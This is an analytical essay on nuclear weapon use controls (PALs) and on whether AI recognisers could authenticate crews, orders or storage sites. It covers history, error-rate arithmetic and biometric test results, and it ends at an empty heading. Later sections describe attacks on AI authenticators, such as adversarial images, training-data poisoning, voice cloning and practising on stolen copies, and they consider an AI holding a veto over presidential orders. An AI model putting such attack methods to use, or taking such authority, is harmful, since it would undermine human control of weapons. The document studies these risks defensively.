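Better locks did not end the argument over keeping US nuclear weapons in Turkey. Proto Thema's *Concerns raised over military presence, nukes stored in Turkey* (2017) reports that personnel at Incirlik air base, where the United States was believed to keep about 50 hydrogen bombs, took part in the 2016 coup attempt, and that the base lost power for several days. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005), a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that the versions of the bomb made for fighter aircraft have twelve-digit locks. A former senior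 NATO official nevertheless wanted any weapons in Turkey removed.

### The French test in Algeria, 1961

France's fourth nuclear test, Gerboise verte ("green jerboa"), took place in the Algerian desert on 25 April 1961, right at the end of the four-day generals' revolt. Some writers on PALs say France set off a nuclear device in Algeria to keep it from mutinous soldiers, but they wrongly date the revolt to 1960. The historian Vaïsse (2021), in *The Algiers Putsch*, dates its start to 22 April 1961, when the rebels announced on Algiers radio that the army had seized Algeria and the Sahara. Jadaliyya, an online magazine, notes that the first three tests were all in 1960, which may explain the mistake.

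The motive is harder to establish. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) points out that preparations for the test were already under way when the generals acted. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013), which introduces a study of the episode, asks whether Paris brought the test forward to keep nuclear material from the rebels. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais put a question mark in the title of his monograph on the subject. If the test was planned for that week anyway, its timing needs no special explanation, although the government may well have been glad to be rid of the device. It is plausible that Paris ordered the explosion purely to deny the rebels a bomb, but these historians do not go that far.

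A lock would have been of limited use here because engineers preparing a test need access to the device. Detonating the device was the surest way to keep it from the rebels, but France could do this only because it had a test site ready.

### Eight zeros

In 2004 Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the early 1970s, reported that the code on the missiles' launch lock had been 00000000 for years. Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, reportedly chose it so that the lock could not delay a launch. Elliott repeats the story and adds that the locks came into real use only in 1977, nearly twenty years after they were installed. They cannot have been installed that early, because the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility study on Minuteman locks in August 1963. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

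Elliott also noticed that eight digits do not match any known category of PAL. In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has collected the public information on PALs, thinks this is because Blair confused them with other use control systems. The Minuteman's coded control is indeed in the launch system, not the warhead. Blair used the wrong name, so the story is not about PALs, but the code may still have been all zeros.

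Blair had first-hand knowledge and had also become a prominent critic of how the United States controlled its nuclear forces. The Air Force had the records and an obvious reason to deny the story. The usual date for working controls on missiles and bombers, 1976 or 1977, also comes from Blair, so it is not independent evidence. Both statements may be literally true. If the lock was not yet in operation and crews left its dials at zero, nobody "used" the code to enable anything. A launch checklist from the period would probably settle this, but none has become public.

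People who accept the story disagree about the reason. In *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 exchange on a cryptography mailing list, one contributor attributes the zeros to the need to be certain of retaliation. Another blames politics for much of the resistance to locks, saying senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. If Blair was right, the lock gave no protection against the people most able to misuse the missiles, because every crew knew the code. The remaining safeguard was that several officers had to act together.

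### Why submarines relied on their crews

The American navy went without PALs on its submarine missiles for decades. A submarine at sea is hard to steal, and no foreign soldiers have custody of its weapons, so the problem that led to the European locks did not arise. The navy's main objection was that a submarine that needed a code from shore would be useless if the message never came. The submarine's purpose was to retaliate after an attack that might have destroyed the senders.

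Radio that reaches a deeply submerged submarine is also very slow, which made sending codes inconvenient, though not impossible. Extremely low frequency signals carried about one bit a minute after error correction. A random twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so it would take about 40 minutes to send. Other radio bands are faster, at roughly the speed of a slow teleprinter, but a submarine has to bring an antenna near the surface to use them.

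The navy relied instead on a procedure that made a secret launch very difficult, because it involved announcements over the public address system, several keys held by different people, and the participation of most of the crew. This protects well against one deranged officer, but much less well if the captain and crew mistakenly believe that an order is genuine, or agree to act without one. By 1997 the navy was planning to add coded controls, which suggests that the communication problem had never been decisive.

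*Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes the later arrangement. Once the crew have authenticated an order, they open safes and compare the codes inside with the one they received, and two senior officers take the firing key from another safe. The warheads themselves have PALs, but technicians unlock these before fitting the warheads to the missiles.

The codes also stop protecting against unauthorised launch once a president has sent them. A president who fears losing contact may release a universal code that lets crews fire all their missiles, including those the president meant to hold back. On land, ten people control a squadron of 50 missiles, and with the code, two "votes" are enough to launch. To take back control, the codes must then be changed. Blair and colleagues estimate that this often takes a full day at a missile base, and that some submarines might need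 days or weeks just to return to port.

### Britain, Russia, Pakistan and the others

Much less is public about other countries. In 1975, researchers working for Congress warned that their survey, *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, rested only on open literature and "our own logical inferences". The same warning would be fair for most accounts today.

Britain is the clearest example of a country that could have fitted locks but chose not to. In the 1960s the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, recommended PALs for British weapons. The Royal Navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. The BBC, which reported this in 2007 from papers in the National Archives, also reported that until 1998 the air force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like the one for a bicycle lock. British submarine crews can still launch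 without a code from shore. The prime minister leaves each captain a sealed letter with instructions in case the government is destroyed.

Accounts of Soviet nuclear controls conflict. Reed wrote that the United States offered the Soviet government information about PALs as early as 1971, but that the Soviets were not interested because they relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". By his account, the Soviet Union never had PALs. But General Anatoli Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment of missiles to Cuba, implied that there were technical controls at some point, and Blair described central control of Soviet strategic missiles as very strict. These accounts may describe different weapons or different years. It is also easy to confuse a control in the missile launch system with a lock in the warhead, as the eight-zeros dispute shows.

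The break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 put these controls under pressure that nobody had planned for. About 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, with missiles and bombers to deliver them, but Moscow kept the launch codes and the command network, so Ukraine could not simply launch the missiles. The codes gave Moscow time but were probably not a permanent barrier, because Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles and guidance systems, and the country had engineers who could have tried to replace the controls. Ukraine's leaders gave up the weapons in exchange for security assurances and economic help, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. No one found out how long the controls would have held against a determined state. Stopping such a state was the hardest of the four aims that Wiesner set out for Kennedy.

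Pakistani officials have said that their weapons need codes, which Pakistan developed itself, and that two or three people must take part in any use. Outsiders have no good way to check these claims. China and India are thought to have kept warheads apart from missiles in peacetime for most of their history, so a thief or rebel unit would have had to seize both. Missile submarines weaken that protection because they carry warheads and missiles together at sea. Very little is known about locks in Israel or North Korea. A North Korean law of 2022 calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks the command system, which would be hard to reconcile with codes held only by the leader.

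### Whether to share the technology

If locks reduce the danger from stolen weapons, every nuclear state should have good ones, including states that the United States distrusts. American officials have partly accepted this argument, since there is considerable evidence that they offered PAL designs to other nuclear powers. Offering designs while keeping details of the locks secret makes more sense if the secrecy is mainly aimed at terrorists and countries without nuclear weapons, who would gain most from knowing how to use someone else's bomb.

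The question became urgent with Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan protect its weapons and had considered sharing PALs, but decided that the law did not allow it. The Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch". Tim Dierks, a contributor to the same cryptography mailing list, suggested that engineers could get round this distrust by publishing an open design that any state could inspect and build for itself. Bellovin (2007), in *Open-source PAL*, did not think this would be fruitful. An open design would remove one reason for suspicion but could not easily solve the bypass problem, because resistance to bypass depends on how the lock fits into a particular weapon, and no government is likely to publish those details.

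A more basic objection is that a lock can make a dangerous deployment look safe. A country that keeps its warheads in a few guarded stores, apart from the missiles, might decide that locked weapons can go to units in the field, much as American commanders did. Suppose, for illustration, that a lock makes a captured weapon ten times less likely to be usable, but dispersal makes capture twenty times more likely. The risk that someone captures a usable weapon then doubles. Without the dispersal, the lock would cut that risk by nine-tenths. Sharing locks is therefore most attractive when a state has already dispersed its weapons or will do so anyway. For a state that still keeps warheads apart, help with guards and storage carries less of this danger.

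### Choices, and the cases nobody hears about

Locks were rarely missing for technical reasons. Kennedy's order to fit them came only four months before the Cuban crisis, after long dispute, and was twelve years old by 1974. The British navy refused a device that its ally already had in service. If Blair was right about Minuteman, the lock was installed but its owners chose to make it useless. The best counterexample is the Davy Crockett, which OpEdNews describes as too small for a PAL. Even so, the United States chose to deploy it without a lock and kept it in West Germany until 1967, despite worries about unauthorised firing.

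These cases are a poor sample of what has happened. They became public because a president taped his meetings, an official wrote his memoirs, a former launch officer spoke out or an archive released its files. Most are American largely because the United States has declassified more than other nuclear states. If a lock stopped a rogue officer, or an officer got further than anyone has admitted, both the state and the officer would have reasons to keep it secret.

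The absence of any known unauthorised nuclear detonation also doesn't prove much about locks. Adding together the years that each of the nine nuclear states has held weapons gives about 500 country-years, and many of the weapons had no coded lock for much of that time. If the chance of such a detonation were 0.6 per cent per country per year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of having none in 500 country-years. The clean record is therefore compatible with a risk as high as about 5 per cent a year across nine countries. The calculation treats every country and year as equally dangerous, which they certainly were not, and the true risk may be far lower.

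## What an AI authenticator would have to achieve

There is no historical failure rate for weapon locks, so the case for adding AI to them has to rest on engineering. An AI authenticator here means a recognition system that accepts or rejects a person, an order or an object as genuine. Its designers would need to know what mistakes it makes and how they combine with the mistakes of the existing lock. They would also need to show, before any theft or war, that the mistakes are rare enough. How much they would have to prove depends largely on where they put the authenticator.

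### Inside the weapon, in the chain of orders, or at the fence

The hardest place to put a recogniser is inside the weapon. The Department of Defense expects a weapon to stay reliable in "normal environments", which can include temperatures from minus 180 to plus 155 degrees Fahrenheit and the jolt of a missile launch. In "abnormal environments", such as a plane crash or a fire, the weapon need not work afterwards, but it must not explode. A recogniser inside it would have to meet both demands. It would also need power and a camera, microphone or other sensor. The wiring for these might open another path through the barrier that shields the weapon's critical parts from stray electricity. Engineers could repair or retrain the recogniser only when they had access to the weapon.

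American design rules would limit such a recogniser to a small role. A modern American weapon cannot arm without a signal of human intent. A person has to enter that signal, so designers may not store it in the weapon. A recogniser that armed the weapon by itself after accepting the crew would have to contain the signal, which the rule forbids. A recogniser could still block a crew that had entered everything correctly.

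AI could instead help to authenticate orders on their way from the President to the crew. It might compare a voice with recordings, or flag something odd about a message whose codes are correct. Engineers could reach the equipment, which would be in buildings, vehicles and aircraft, but the check would have to work within minutes and use only the data it received. In November 1979, a training tape in an operational American warning computer caused a false alarm. Herbert Lin discusses the incident in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. He thinks an AI system that combined the sensor data would almost certainly have classed it as a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the data that a real attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond that data to recognise the false alarm. A forged order with genuine codes and a good imitation of the President's voice would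 pose the same problem.

The third possibility is to use AI around the weapon, as a guard or monitor. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI could watch the cameras and sensors at a storage site, check whether the sensors are working, and patrol with drones or robots. Hruby, who later led the NNSA, had directed Sandia and so knew the engineering culture that any such system would have to satisfy. A false alarm at the fence takes up some of the guards' time but does not affect the weapon's lock.

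Even so, a monitor that examines 1,000 video clips a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand would produce about 365 false alarms a year, at a site where a real intrusion may never happen. Guards might start responding more slowly, and an intruder could set off alarms on purpose to encourage this. Hruby and Miller also mention autonomous guns. If these were used, a false alarm could kill someone, and the main advantage of using AI at the fence would be lost.

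### How two modest links meet a demanding standard

The published accident standards show what good evidence for a nuclear safety device looks like. They include the limits of one in a billion in normal conditions and one in a million in an accident. Under a separate rule, if an accident sets off the weapon's conventional explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

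No single component has to achieve one in a million by itself. Modern weapons have two stronglinks, the switches that block electrical energy until they receive the right pattern. Analysis and tests support a figure of better than one in a thousand for the chance that one stronglink fails to isolate the warhead in an accident. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

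The one-in-a-thousand figure allows for physical failure of the link. Lightning or static is much less likely than that to match the link's pattern by chance.

The two links meet the limit only if they fail independently. If one in every hundred failures of the first link has a cause that also opens the second, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the limit, even though each link by itself is as good as before. A Sandia report from the 1980s, *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission*, warned that analysts often neglected this kind of dependence and that it could make an accidental signal more likely.

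Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, explain why accidents produce such shared causes. In a burning aircraft, the layout of the cables, the choice of materials and the computer programs all make some electrical responses more likely than others. Engineers usually can't find out which ones, but Spray and Cooper insist that this doesn't make the aircraft's electrical behaviour random.

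Designers therefore make the two stronglinks as different as they can. One responds to a signal of human intent and the other to the motion of the weapon's flight, and each has its own pattern. A wrong input locks a stronglink in its safe position. The weapon also has "weaklinks", parts that it needs to detonate and that fail in a fire or crash before the stronglinks do. Sandia wanted safety to depend only on these few components, so that nobody would have to predict how the rest of the system behaves in a fire. A learned recogniser would be a poor addition to them, because its behaviour in unusual conditions is hard to predict even without a fire.

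### Why a keyboard would not do

Sandia's engineers also had to decide how a crew should enter the signal of intent. Spray and Cooper concluded that no keyboard could be both safe enough and easy enough to use. If the crew had to type every element of the signal separately, they would be too likely to make a mistake. If they typed a short version and a machine expanded it, the machine would already contain much of the signal, and a few accidental keystrokes could complete it. Spray and Cooper recommended keeping the signal in a separate object, such as a card, that the crew would insert only when they meant to use the weapon.

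This finding concerns accidents. Spray and Cooper consider the "friendly fiddler", a colleague who presses things without meaning harm, and exclude the determined adversary. The finding is not a criticism of typed PAL codes, which guard against thieves, because someone who steals the card can insert it.

It does count against some uses of AI, such as a system that arms a weapon after recognising a commander's face and a spoken phrase. Such a system would be convenient, but it would turn a small human act into a complete arming signal, as the rejected keyboards did, and a misheard conversation might be enough to trigger it. Spray and Cooper also advise against relying on computer algorithms to detect and stop an accidental signal, because the algorithm may itself malfunction in the accident. On their reasoning, a recogniser could be an extra obstacle to a thief, but designers should not count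 it towards meeting the accident standards.

### No public figure for deliberate attack

Without a public limit of this kind for deliberate attack, a designer who lacks access to classified information can't say whether an AI check must let through fewer than one attacker in a million, or fewer than one in a thousand, to be worth installing.

A single limit would be hard to interpret anyway, because an error rate is an average over many attempts and an attacker would try to choose the ones most likely to succeed. If one photograph in a thousand fools a face recogniser in testing, its measured false acceptance rate is one in a thousand. But an attacker who finds that photograph and can present it again under the same conditions may be almost certain to succeed.

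### Adding AI to a code, or letting it replace one

Some useful conclusions follow from arithmetic alone. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate of the code and *b* that of the AI check, with *r* and *s* as their false rejection rates. If the weapon opens only when both are satisfied, and their errors are independent, then:

- the combined false acceptance rate is *a* × *b*
- the combined false rejection rate is *r* + *s* − (*r* × *s*), which is almost exactly *r* + *s* when both are small.

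If either one can open the weapon, the formulas change places. False acceptances roughly add, and false rejections multiply.

The table uses invented but reasonable numbers. The thief has ten guesses at a six-digit code, so the code's false acceptance rate is 1 in 100,000. The authorised crew fail to enter a valid code once in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because the message was garbled. The AI check makes each kind of mistake once in 1,000 attempts.

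| Arrangement | Wrong person gets in | Right crew locked out |
|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Code and AI both required | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 910 |
| Code or AI sufficient | About 1 in 990 | 1 in 10 million |

Requiring both the code and the AI check makes the weapon a thousand times harder for a thief to unlock by guessing, but it also locks out the authorised crew eleven times as often. Accepting the AI check when the code is missing almost eliminates lockouts, but makes the weapon about a hundred times easier to break into than with the code alone.

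Adding three digits to the code would protect against guessing as well as adding AI does, without a camera or training data. Ten guesses at a nine-digit code also succeed once in 100 million attempts, and the twelve-digit locks already do better. The case for AI is much stronger against someone who has stolen the code. A code alone then gives no protection, while the recogniser in the table would still reject 999 strangers in 1,000. A second code held by someone else could give similar protection, so AI should be compared with another code, taking into account the difficulty of keeping that code secret.

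Designers would also have to decide what happens when the recogniser rejects the right crew. The obvious solution is an override, perhaps a special code from headquarters. But for anyone who can obtain it, an override turns a lock that requires both checks back into one that accepts either, so a thief would target the override. This complicates one of Lin's tests for lower-risk uses of AI, that people should be able to separate the AI from the rest of the system and carry on without it. The test makes sense for a camera at the fence, but an attacker who can make the AI in a lock fail then faces only the weaker arrangement the owner has prepared for that failure.

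### A hundred weapons

A false rejection rate of one in a thousand becomes a problem when a government has to unlock many weapons at once. If each of 100 weapons has an independent recogniser that wrongly rejects one attempt in a thousand, the chance that all of them unlock is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 per cent. With 1,000 weapons, it falls to about 37 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance that all 100 unlock, each recogniser could wrongly reject only about one attempt in 10,000.

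Losing one weapon in a hundred may not matter much to a military commander, and on these figures the average loss is only a tenth of a weapon. Failures with a shared cause are a greater worry. If all 100 recognisers ran the same software, a flaw might make them all refuse together on one occasion in a thousand. Each weapon would have the same false rejection rate as before, and the chance that all 100 unlock would rise to 99.9 per cent, but on the remaining occasions none would unlock. With independent errors, the chance of such a total failure would be negligible. An enemy who discovered the flaw might also be able to choose when the failure happened.

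Second attempts raise the same problem. If the errors are independent, a crew who try twice will be locked out only once in a million times, though a stranger's chance of getting in nearly doubles. But if the recogniser rejected an officer because he was wearing a gas mask, it will probably reject him again. In wartime, masks, smoke, injuries and exhaustion affect whole crews on the same day, and may be missing from the system's training data.

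A shared cause can also help an attacker get past both checks. The figure of 1 in 100 million applies only to a stranger who has to defeat the code and the recogniser separately. An insider may have both the code and a face the recogniser accepts. If such insiders made one in twenty of all unauthorised attempts, and nothing else stopped them, at least one attempt in twenty would succeed however accurate the recogniser was. Reducing its error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million would hardly change the overall success rate. The two-person rule protects better against this threat because it requires a second insider.

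### A secret code and a learned recogniser

A code has two advantages over recognising someone's face or walk. Its owner can replace it after a leak, but a general can't replace a face or walk that someone has copied. Counting the possible codes also shows how hard a random one is to guess, without any trials.

The accuracy of a learned recogniser has to be established by testing, and the number of tests needed to show a very low error rate is impractically large. Under a standard statistical rule, if *n* independent trials produce no errors, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error, one in a million takes about 3 million, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Sandia's engineers reached their figures for stronglinks without millions of crash tests, by building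 simple devices whose failures they could analyse from first principles and then testing those devices. No equivalent analysis is available for large neural networks, which most modern recognition systems use.

Lin argues that machine learning is statistics, and that people who inspect a model's internal numbers generally can't turn them into rules they understand. A developer can report that the system accepted the right officer 9,990 times in 10,000, but may be unable to say why it rejected him the other ten times. This hardly matters for an office door, because somebody can let him in and adjust the system later.

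The trials also measure the system's performance only under the conditions tested. Hruby and Miller use the term "brittle failure" for failure in situations outside a system's training, and point out that nuclear work offers little real data. No recordings exist of crews authenticating themselves during a nuclear war, so developers would have to fill such gaps with simulations. Retraining the system could also change its errors, so that the old trials no longer applied.

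An AI authenticator would also have to withstand deliberate deception. Hruby and Miller describe changes to an image that people can't see but that make a model misclassify it. An attacker might also corrupt the training data, and the damage can be hard to detect before the system makes a mistake. Someone who obtains a copy of the recogniser can practise in private, where a limit on tries has no effect. If each independent attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 700 attempts, and can then use the successful one on the real weapon. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer. By contrast, practising on a copy of a well-designed lock doesn't reveal the code to the real one.

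A face is still harder to hand over than a code, although the difference shrinks as imitation improves. This can be a drawback in war, because if the authorised people are dead, a deputy or replacement crew can be given a code within minutes, but a recognition system can accept them only if they are already on file.

Older, rule-based AI avoids part of this problem because people write its rules as explicit "if this, then that" instructions, which an inspector can read. Hruby and Miller cite three researchers who expected nuclear systems to use this kind of AI because a failure would be so serious. Such a program can check whether a message arrived by the right route and in the right format. It fails in situations its rules don't cover, and nobody has managed to write satisfactory rules for recognising a face. Rule-based AI would therefore add less to existing locks than other kinds of AI,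 although inspectors could approve it most easily.

### What the proposals ask for

Specialists have published more modest proposals than a weapon that recognises its owner. Lin's go no further than staff vetting and physical access. He suggests looking at how many of his tests for safe use an application meets, without combining them into one score, because tests such as low stakes and a clear right answer offer different kinds of reassurance. Commercial experience counts in favour of face and gait recognition, although Lin cautions that civilian success doesn't always carry over to military work.

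Hruby and Miller see clear benefits and manageable risks in using AI for physical security. Of the uses they compare in nuclear command and control, they rate reliable communication as the most beneficial and least risky. AI could look for intruders in the network and reroute messages when part of it is damaged. This would be useful in the American NC3 system, which consists of more than 200 separate systems. AI used this way would support authentication without deciding whether an order is genuine. But each AI defence also gives attackers a new target.

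They say that before applying AI to NC3, developers should create new methods of testing AI for uses where failure would be catastrophic, find ways to make it fail safely, and learn from less dangerous military systems. In 2021, they judged that methods for testing military AI were at a very early stage.

The same concern remained five years later. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the American non-profit that had published their paper, called for every nuclear-armed country to carry out new "fail-safe reviews". These are independent, periodic examinations of how well a country's nuclear systems guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams argues in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that past reviews assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that people can test them adequately, and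 that these assumptions may no longer hold. She adds that the people who build the most advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp see less urgency, at least in Washington. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), they say that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work on cybersecurity for NC3 has continued. Their view conflicts less with Williams's than it seems to, because Williams is worried partly about intelligence and targeting tools that influence nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear forces. Those tools are close to the areas where Scharre and Depp see the Pentagon moving fastest.

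Reviewers can't be expected to prove an AI lock safe if nobody knows how to test one, but they could still find out where a country has installed AI, what would happen if it failed, and whether anyone can switch it off. Lin's view of arms control makes such national reviews more important. He thinks countries couldn't verify an agreement to limit AI in nuclear systems, because inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code that is actually running on it. If he is right, safety would depend mostly on each country's care with its own systems, and a government with an excellent AI lock would have trouble proving its quality to its neighbours.

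### What American law says about AI and authentication

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, made it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It says AI could do so by affecting how weapon systems function, how crews validate communications from command authorities, or the principle that carrying out a President's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The section applies directly to an AI authenticator for orders, because the authenticator would validate those communications.

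The section consists of a "sense of Congress", which is a formal opinion, and a statement of policy, rather than a ban. Congress set no maximum error rate, test or penalty. It welcomed some uses of AI, including protecting strategic communications and early-warning networks, planning, and modelling how weapons work. Weapon locks are not on that list. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode reads the section as allowing AI in early warning and communications as long as people keep the final decision. Encode helped develop the provision, so it is well informed about the intention but also has an interest in presenting the result as important.

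How the policy would apply to an AI lock is debatable. A recogniser that could only refuse orders would leave the human action necessary, which seems to satisfy the third principle. But the action would no longer be sufficient, because a properly authorised crew could follow every step correctly and still be locked out. That might well count as compromising how the weapon functions or how the crew validate an order. A recogniser that could accept an order without the usual codes would be much harder to defend under the same wording. The policy therefore fits AI as an additional check better than AI as a replacement, but it gives no figure for how many false refusals would amount to "compromise".

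### Two limits that better engineering cannot remove

A lock protects a weapon only if the weapon's owner installs it and keeps it working. A more accurate AI authenticator would not change this, because it would still belong to the owner, who decides what it should accept.

The other limit is that authentication only establishes who gave an order. It cannot stop a foolish or mistaken order from the right person, which is still authorised use. If a false alarm like the one in 1979 convinced a President that missiles were on their way, the resulting order would come from the right person with the right codes, and an ideal authenticator would pass it, as would every lock further down the chain.

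Someone could try to build a system that also judged whether the order was wise. Lin doubts that computers will soon show the wisdom, compassion and mercy that he thinks such decisions need. Even if they did, the system would hold a veto over the President, which is not use control. Whoever trained it or could alter it would also gain a share of the authority that the lock was supposed to protect.

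## Tests of AI that recognises people, warheads and nuclear material

Tests of fingerprint, face and radiation recognition have measured error rates that can replace some of the invented ones used so far. All of these tests took place outside a weapon, and none tried a recogniser in a PAL or on a crew in gas masks. If a weapons laboratory has run such tests, the results are probably secret.

### Fingerprints

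*MINEX III Compliant Submissions*, a table that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated on 16 November 2026, gives the most recent figures. Companies send NIST software that turns fingerprints into templates and compares them. A template is a compact record of features such as the points where ridges end or fork. For its strictest published figure, NIST allows each program no more than one false match in 10,000 comparisons and measures how often it fails to match two prints of the same finger.

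The best program, which IDEMIA submitted in 2026, failed 0.177 per cent of the time, or about once in 565 attempts. The worst failed about 2 per cent of the time, eleven times as often, although it also met NIST's requirements for the list. A government that bought "NIST-compliant" software could therefore get a very reliable lock or one that fails often enough to inconvenience its users.

A false match rate of one in 10,000 gives the same protection as a four-digit code against a single random guess. This is useful for a door lock but weak compared with modern PALs, whose codes have up to twelve digits. A fingerprint is valuable mainly because a thief can't learn it by looking over someone's shoulder.

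NIST also publishes results for two fingers at a much looser setting, which allows up to one false match in 100. At that setting, the best programs refused the right person only about seven times in a million. Admitting one stranger in 100 might be acceptable for an office, but probably not for a weapon store.

NIST runs these comparisons on stored prints, so they don't measure how well a fingerprint reader works when a soldier has burned fingers or when the device has been out in the dust for a month.

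### Faces

Face recognition can check whether a visitor matches the photograph on a badge, or search a database for anyone who looks like the visitor. NIST tests these two tasks separately.

For the badge check, Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* gave the leading results as of August 2020. On visa photographs and police mugshots, the best programs wrongly rejected between 0.25 and 0.35 per cent of genuine pairs when set to allow one false match in a million. That setting is a hundred times stricter than the one in the fingerprint test, but the rejection rate was not much higher. The comparison is rough because the tests used different data.

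ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that when software from the Japanese company NEC searched a database for people who were in it, it missed 0.15 per cent of them. At the same setting, about one in 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned a match. Both results are old for a fast-moving field, and today's best programs probably do better.

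The badge check suits a weapon store better, because in a search a stranger can get in by resembling anybody on the list. Suppose a program wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and 5,000 people are allowed through the gate. If the errors are independent, a stranger has about one chance in 200 of matching at least one of them. In a badge check, a stranger with a stolen badge has to resemble its owner, and his chance is one in a million.

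Performance also depends on the type of photograph. In March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a new program from the company ROC had the fourth-lowest rejection rate for pairs of mugshots, but came fourteenth in a category where faces were turned at least 45 degrees to the side. Easy categories such as mugshots are close to what a camera records when staff stop and look into it at a gate, but not to what it records when people cross a yard.

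Results outside the laboratory have been much worse. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that involved a mistaken face match. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the footage was not pregnant. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years and noted that false alarms were more common in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

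Much of this would not apply to a weapon store, which has good photographs of a small number of cooperative people. But in the Woodruff case, people also failed by trusting a match over what they could see. Guards could make the opposite mistake and let in an intruder because the system had accepted them. The Rite Aid case shows that an average error rate can hide a much higher one for some of the people who have to use the system every day.

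### Fakes, disguises and cloned voices

The false match rates come from comparing ordinary people with each other, none of whom is using a mask of someone else's face or a copy of someone else's finger. Evaluators have to test fakes separately by measuring the share of a particular type that gets through, and the result applies only to that type.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fingerprint reader accepts one stranger in 10,000 but one good artificial finger in 20. An attacker who can make such a finger is then 500 times as likely to be accepted as a stranger, and the one-in-10,000 rate doesn't measure that risk. The problem is general, because league tables show buyers the rate for strangers rather than the rate for fakes, which is the one attackers care about.

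Admission systems that require a positive match are harder to fool by disguise than watch lists are, because hiding one's identity isn't enough to get in. A dismissed employee who grows a beard may get past a camera that is looking for him, but the beard doesn't help him pass as a colleague at the gate.

A guard beside the reader also helps, because he can see whether the finger belongs to the visitor and whether the visitor is wearing a rubber mask. Nobody can do this for an order that arrives by radio or telephone, where a voice recogniser would have only the sound to judge by. The most important voices in nuclear command, such as a president's, are among the most widely recorded in the world, so an attacker has plenty of material for training an imitation. Asking the speaker to repeat a random phrase defeats a simple recording, but not software that can produce any phrase in the right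 voice.

A low error rate among honest speakers would therefore be weak support for using voice recognition to authenticate launch orders. Testers would need to measure its error rate against the best available imitations, and measure it again whenever the imitations improved. A voice check might still help by catching crude frauds, provided that the crew did not relax their other checks when a voice passed.

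### How many honest people an insider detector would flag

Face recognition does not help against an insider who has authorised access. The alternative is to look for suspicious behaviour, as in Lin's proposed AI-assisted staff vetting.

Suppose a nuclear force has 10,000 vetted staff and one of them is planning to misuse a weapon. In a year, the software has a 90 per cent chance of flagging that person and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 100 honest people and, on average, 0.9 insiders, or about 111 honest people for each insider caught. With ten insiders, the ratio would fall to about 11 to 1. With only one insider, a ratio of 1 to 1 would require the software to wrongly flag only about one honest person in 11,000.

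A large organisation can handle a hundred private reviews a year. But if a flag means removal from duty, staff who expect a bad month to end their careers may begin to hide their debts and drinking, and reviewers who have cleared ninety people in a row may not look very hard at the next.

Checking people more often would flag more honest people. If the software checked everyone monthly and its errors were independent from month to month, it would flag about 1,136 honest people at least once in a year. In practice the errors would not be independent, because the software would keep flagging the same people for the same harmless habits. This would make the reviewers' job easier, but it would be harder on the people who were repeatedly flagged.

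The assumed 90 per cent is also nearly impossible to check, because real nuclear insiders are so rare. Even if the software caught all of ten genuine cases it had never seen, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Developers could test it on actors hired to behave suspiciously, but that would measure how well it detects actors rather than real insiders.

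Behavioural screening can still be useful. Existing vetting has the same base-rate problem, and software may do the first sift more consistently than a tired official. But given these limits, the software can only supply leads, and the rule requiring two people at a weapon has to stay.

### Checking a warhead without learning how it works

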